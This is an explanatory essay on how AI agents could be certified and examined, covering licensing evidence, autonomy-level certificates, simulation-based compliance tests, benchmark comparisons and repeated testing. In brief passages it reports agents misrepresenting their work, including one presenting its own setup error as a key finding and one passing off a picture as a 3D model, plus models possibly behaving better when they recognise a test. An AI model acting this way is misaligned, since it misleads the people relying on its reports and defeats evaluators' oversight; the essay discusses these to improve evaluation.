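A customer who distrusts strangers' ratings can rely on an examiner instead, as the café owner does when she hires a licensed electrician. Suppose that 60% of the people who offer electrical work in her town are competent, and that the examination passes 90% of those and 20% of the others. Of the people who pass, 87% are competent. If a cramming course then lets 60% of the incompetent candidates pass, that figure falls to 69%, even though the examination hasn't changed. The economist Michael Spence argued in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) that a credential can be informative even if studying for it teaches nothing useful, provided that it is harder for weak candidates to get than for strong ones. This condition is less likely to hold for agents, because a developer can train a model on thousands of questions like the examiner's, and every copy of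 the model then benefits.

### Whether licensing improves quality

Many governments require a license for certain jobs, but the evidence that this improves the work is mixed. A 2015 White House report, *Occupational Licensing*, found that stricter licensing was associated with better quality in only two of the 12 studies it reviewed. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020) examined an online market for home repairs. Customers paid more attention to reviews and prices than to licenses, and stricter licensing rules were associated with higher prices but not with more satisfied customers.

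*What Does Certification Tell Us About Teacher Effectiveness?* (Kane, Rockoff and Staiger, 2008) compared teachers in New York City. Having a certificate made little difference to pupils' test results, but results varied a lot among teachers with the same certificate. A teacher's performance in the first two years predicted later results better than the certificate did, which favors probation over credentials.

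Licensing and examinations have also done well in some studies. Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020) found that licensing midwives in the early twentieth century reduced deaths among American mothers by several percent. Tamblyn and colleagues (2007) followed more than 3,000 Canadian doctors and found that those who had communicated badly in a clinical examination later received more complaints. That examination used actors as patients, so it resembled the job. Licensing seems to help most when untrained workers are common and dangerous, and an examination is more useful the more closely it resembles the work.

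### Certifying how much an agent does alone

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose a certificate that states the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, instructions, tools and environment. They define five levels by the user's role and illustrate them with an agent that helps someone study how generative AI affects the US economy.

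| Level | User's role | What happens with the economics question |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans the work, and the agent suggests searches or summarizes reports on request |
| L2 | Collaborator | Both edit the plan and do parts of it, and the user can take over at any time |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work but asks for advice, and the user can request changes |
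| L4 | Approver | The agent comes to the user only when stuck or when an action needs approval |
| L5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report, and the user can only watch or switch it off |

To get a certificate, a developer would give a third party a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case". This is a written argument, with evidence, that the agent stays at or below a particular level of autonomy. California requires a similar safety case from driverless car companies. The third party would run its own private tests, then issue the certificate or ask for changes. Other developers and agents could read the certificate before working with the agent. This would help them put together a team, because a group made up entirely of L1 agents would just wait for instructions.

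Unlike an electrician's license, this certificate does not cover the quality of the work. An L2 bookkeeping agent could consult its user whenever it should and still enter the wrong amounts. The level is also an imperfect guide to risk. Feng and colleagues point out that if an L4 agent can earn money on its own after one simple approval, it is about as risky as an L5 agent that needs none. How much approval reduces the risk depends on the person approving, and Claude Code's testers let most of the dangerous commands through.

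Feng and colleagues also suggest measuring an agent's level by how much help it needs. An examiner would first have the agent do a set of tasks alone, then allow approvals, then advice, and so on until its results were good enough. This differs from what the certificate is supposed to state. A reckless agent that never asks for help might fail alone, succeed when the examiner stepped in, and get a low level, but at work it would carry on alone and fail. The examiner should instead record how often the agent stops to ask when it should.

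Different proposals also use the same labels for different things. An L2 agent works alongside its user in this scheme, but in *The Digital Apprentice* an L2 agent works alone. An employer who saw "L2" on a certificate would have to know which scale it referred to.

### Certifying by simulation

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes examining whether an agent follows the rules of its industry. The method starts with an ontology, a structured description of an industry's roles, regulations and measures. For a compliance agent at a financial company, the ontology would record that the agent may report suspicious transactions but may not approve loans.

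A program then turns each regulation into test cases. American financial companies must report cash transactions above $10,000, for example, so the program would write one case in which the agent should file a report, one in which it should catch a violation, and others just above and below the threshold. It would also add attempts to trick the agent. Another AI model marks the answers. An agent that passes at least 95% of the cases gets a "Trust Certificate" and can be deployed. One that scores between 80% and 95% needs a person's approval, and the software blocks any agent that scores lower.

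Tuan and Sanyal describe an agent that checked a Vietnamese bank's new customers against a sanctions list. In a trial that didn't affect real accounts, it handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches because a badly configured rule, which the simulation then exposed, dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. If there were 29 cases in total, the agent scored 93%, enough to start work with a person's approval, although both mistakes were the kind it was meant to prevent. A single pass mark gives such mistakes the same weight as any other. Driving examiners avoid this by failing a candidate for one dangerous error, and Utah's newer pilot programs have a similar rule.

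The pilot study tested the examination, not a certificate. AI models wrote 1,800 test cases for five combinations of industry and country, and the researchers checked how many of 125 regulations the cases covered. Cases based on the ontology covered 48.3%, but the proposal requires 95%. A common method based on invented customer types covered 33.1%, and a simple request that gave the model only the agent's role and industry covered 41%. The ontology did not significantly outperform the simple request.

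The researchers planted 25 faults in agents to see whether the tests would expose them. In the main run, tests based on the ontology caught 40% on average, the lowest of the four methods, though the differences could be due to chance. An examination that misses more than half of the planted faults is a poor basis for letting an agent handle money. Tuan, who founded the company that develops the system, reported these results openly. According to the paper, the pass marks are illustrative, and no agent in the pilot reached 95%.

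### Schemes in use and schemes on paper

Companies can already get certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023. An auditor checks how the company manages AI, for example whether it assesses risks and assigns responsibility for them. The certificate doesn't show that the company's agents are reliable, because a company with excellent procedures can still have a bad agent.

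The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that launched in July 2025, has a certification standard for agents called AIUC-1, arranges audits against it, and offers insurance for losses that agents cause. Insurance can make a certificate more believable, because an insurer that approves bad agents has to pay for their mistakes. The price is also informative, because an insurer that charges one company four times as much as another for the same cover presumably expects the first company's agents to cause greater losses.

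But an insurer can also protect itself by excluding the most likely losses, so a customer has to read the policy as well as the certificate. Unlike house fires, which mostly happen one at a time, a bad update to a popular model could cause losses for thousands of insured companies on the same day. An insurer may therefore set the strictest limits on cover for the failures that customers fear most.

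Some governments already decide whether particular systems are allowed to work. Utah's waiver for Doctronic acts as a kind of license, and California issues permits for driverless cars. Each waiver or permit covers one company's system in one kind of work.

The other efforts are mostly preparation. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, which Tuan and Sanyal describe as covering identity, security and interoperability (whether different companies' agents can work together). An identity standard would help a customer check that a certificate belongs to the agent she is dealing with, but not whether the agent can do the work. Vietnam's law on AI took effect in March 2026 and treats AI in banking and insurance as high-risk, but financial companies have until September 2027 to comply. As of June 2026, Tuan and Sanyal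 knew of no standard for business agents comparable to those for software in aircraft, cars and medical devices.

### Two models with the same score

Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then roughly tied it.

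Epoch also gave both models tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's model averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's. An employer who looked only at the index would have had no reason to prefer either model. None of the six models tested met the standard on any task.

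The index predicted performance on the work tasks better a month earlier. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*), and both averaged 65% on the work tasks in October (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). So models that nearly tied on the index tied on the work tasks in one month and differed widely in the next. That is too little evidence to tell how well the index usually predicts, but it shows that the index can miss a large difference.

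A score of 65% means that the output met 65% of the requirements on a checklist, and Hong and colleagues stress that a task with this score has still failed. A person would have to find and fix every mistake. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as data analysis, than on work that required judgment. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's style but designed a graph that was too crowded to read easily.

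No model passed any task, partly because of how Epoch chooses its tasks. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and it now partly automates that work. The tests are also small. The October round used 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). All of them came from one organization, which also set the standard and did the grading.

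Another test of professional work, GDPx, gave the opposite ranking. The research company SemiAnalysis built it from 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but called it bad at software engineering. Both rankings may be correct for the tasks they cover. Lee found a similar split in Epoch's index, where GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Fable 5.1 overall but three points behind in software engineering. An employer who needed a programmer would not learn this from a certificate with one overall mark.

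### Freelance projects as an examination

The Remote Labor Index resembles a job more closely than most benchmarks do. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, it consists of 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. Human judges compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered. The score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

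The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. Less than eight months later, Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported that the newer model scored 41.3%, so the best result rose from about six projects to about 99 in just over a year. A certificate based on the 2025 results would have badly underrated the agents on sale a year later.

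These scores depend on the agent's configuration as well as the underlying model. In the test of Fable 5, the Center for AI Safety let the agent work for up to 24 hours and spend up to $150 per project, three times the usual limit. A second agent criticized each draft as a demanding client would, and the first revised it. The resulting score does not cover the same model run with $5 and one attempt.

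A client cannot tell, even from a score of 41.3%, whether her own project is among the successes. Checking can take skill. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, made by an image generator, of a redesigned bathroom. The picture was supposed to show a 3D model, but the model was crude and unfinished, which a client would discover only by opening the file.

### What a human pass implies

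An examiner can test only a small part of any job. An electrician's examination may include 80 questions about wiring, but none about whether he will notice a smell of burning or remember that the café he is working in opens at seven. The examiner leaves these out because nearly everyone who can answer the 80 questions can also do the rest. Abilities tend to occur together in people, so a pass is evidence of many abilities that nobody tested.

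An agent can lack abilities that a person with its other skills would usually have. In Epoch's October test, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. A human researcher who could design and run such an experiment would probably have suspected the setup. An examination written for people might not test for this judgment, because examiners would take it for granted.

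*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) calls this unevenness jaggedness. Mollick considers Fable 5.2 expert at many tasks but well behind people at parts of those tasks. He thinks its gaps are harder to describe now that they are no longer simple errors.

The difficulty of a task for people is also a poor guide to its difficulty for agents. On the Remote Labor Index, agents did no worse on projects that had taken a professional longer. They finished in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but could not transcribe music, which is quick for a skilled musician. An agent that passes a hard question may therefore fail an easy one, so an examination has to include the easy parts of the job, such as stopping when a file is missing or asking whose decision something is. The television agent, which runs on GPT-6.2 Astra, got the last of these wrong despite the model's high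 index score.

### When a certificate should lapse

A driver's license can last for years because a person's driving seldom changes overnight. Tuan and Sanyal would cancel an agent's certificate after any change to its code, its model or the ontology behind the tests. Feng and colleagues would require renewal when the agent's model, instructions, tools or surroundings change, with a faster procedure for minor updates. In their example, an agent gains a tool for editing a database, which creates new situations where it should ask for approval.

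As with Utah's probation, the type of change should matter, here for how much of the examination an agent repeats. An agent with a new model should have to pass the whole examination again. If the agent only gets a new tool, the examiner could repeat the parts that involve the tool and a sample of the rest. The developer should not decide alone which changes are minor, because it benefits from calling them all minor.

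A certificate can also go out of date even if the agent doesn't change. If a government lowers the $10,000 reporting threshold to $5,000, an agent that passed under the old rule may now break the law. Tuan and Sanyal's scheme covers this by tying the certificate to a version of the ontology. A pass also means less once the examination's questions are public, because developers may train models on them, deliberately or not. Some examinations are faulty from the start. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks, verified one, found three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four.

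### Examining agents again and again

The best reply to these objections is that agents can be re-examined often and inexpensively. An operator can test an agent every night on fresh questions without taking it away from its work, while a doctor could not repeat her board examination even every week. One examination also covers every copy with the same configuration. At $150 per project, running an agent through the whole Remote Labor Index costs at most $36,000, excluding the judges' pay. A developer could afford this for every new model.

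Marking the answers cheaply is harder. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge from an AI model, adjusted it until it agreed with human judges about older models, and then tried it on two newer ones.

| Model | Accepted by human judges | Accepted by automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Older models | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The automated judge largely ranked the models in the right order but greatly exaggerated the improvement. It rated GPT-5.5 about six times as good as the older models, while human judges rated it about twice as good. The Center for AI Safety explains that a judge must open and inspect files in professional software, which agents still do badly. Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work. So an automated judge is least reliable when a new model arrives, which is when an agent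 most needs to be examined again.

Frequent examinations also let a developer publish only the best result, much as an operator can run one agent under ten names and advertise the best record. If each examination has 30 cases and a pass mark of 95%, an agent that fails 10% of cases in the long run has an 87% chance of passing at least one of ten examinations. The examiner should therefore publish every attempt or combine the results. Over the combined 300 cases, the agent would be allowed 15 failures but would average 30, so it would almost never pass. Repeating examinations does not help if the agent recognizes them and behaves better in them, as some models may have done in UK AISI's tests.

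Nightly examinations work best for conduct that an ordinary program can check. A program can detect whether an agent filed the required report, emailed an advertiser without approval or tried to delete a live database, and it applies the same standard to new and old models. People still have to judge whether a design is attractive or a research finding is sound, but they could mark a random sample after each major change.

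An operator can also set its own examination, as Epoch did. An accounting firm could keep 100 finished jobs where agents can't access them, and test each new version of an agent on them before it starts work. The set should include a few jobs with wrong client instructions or a missing document. No developer could have trained a model on these jobs, and the firm already knows which answers it accepted.
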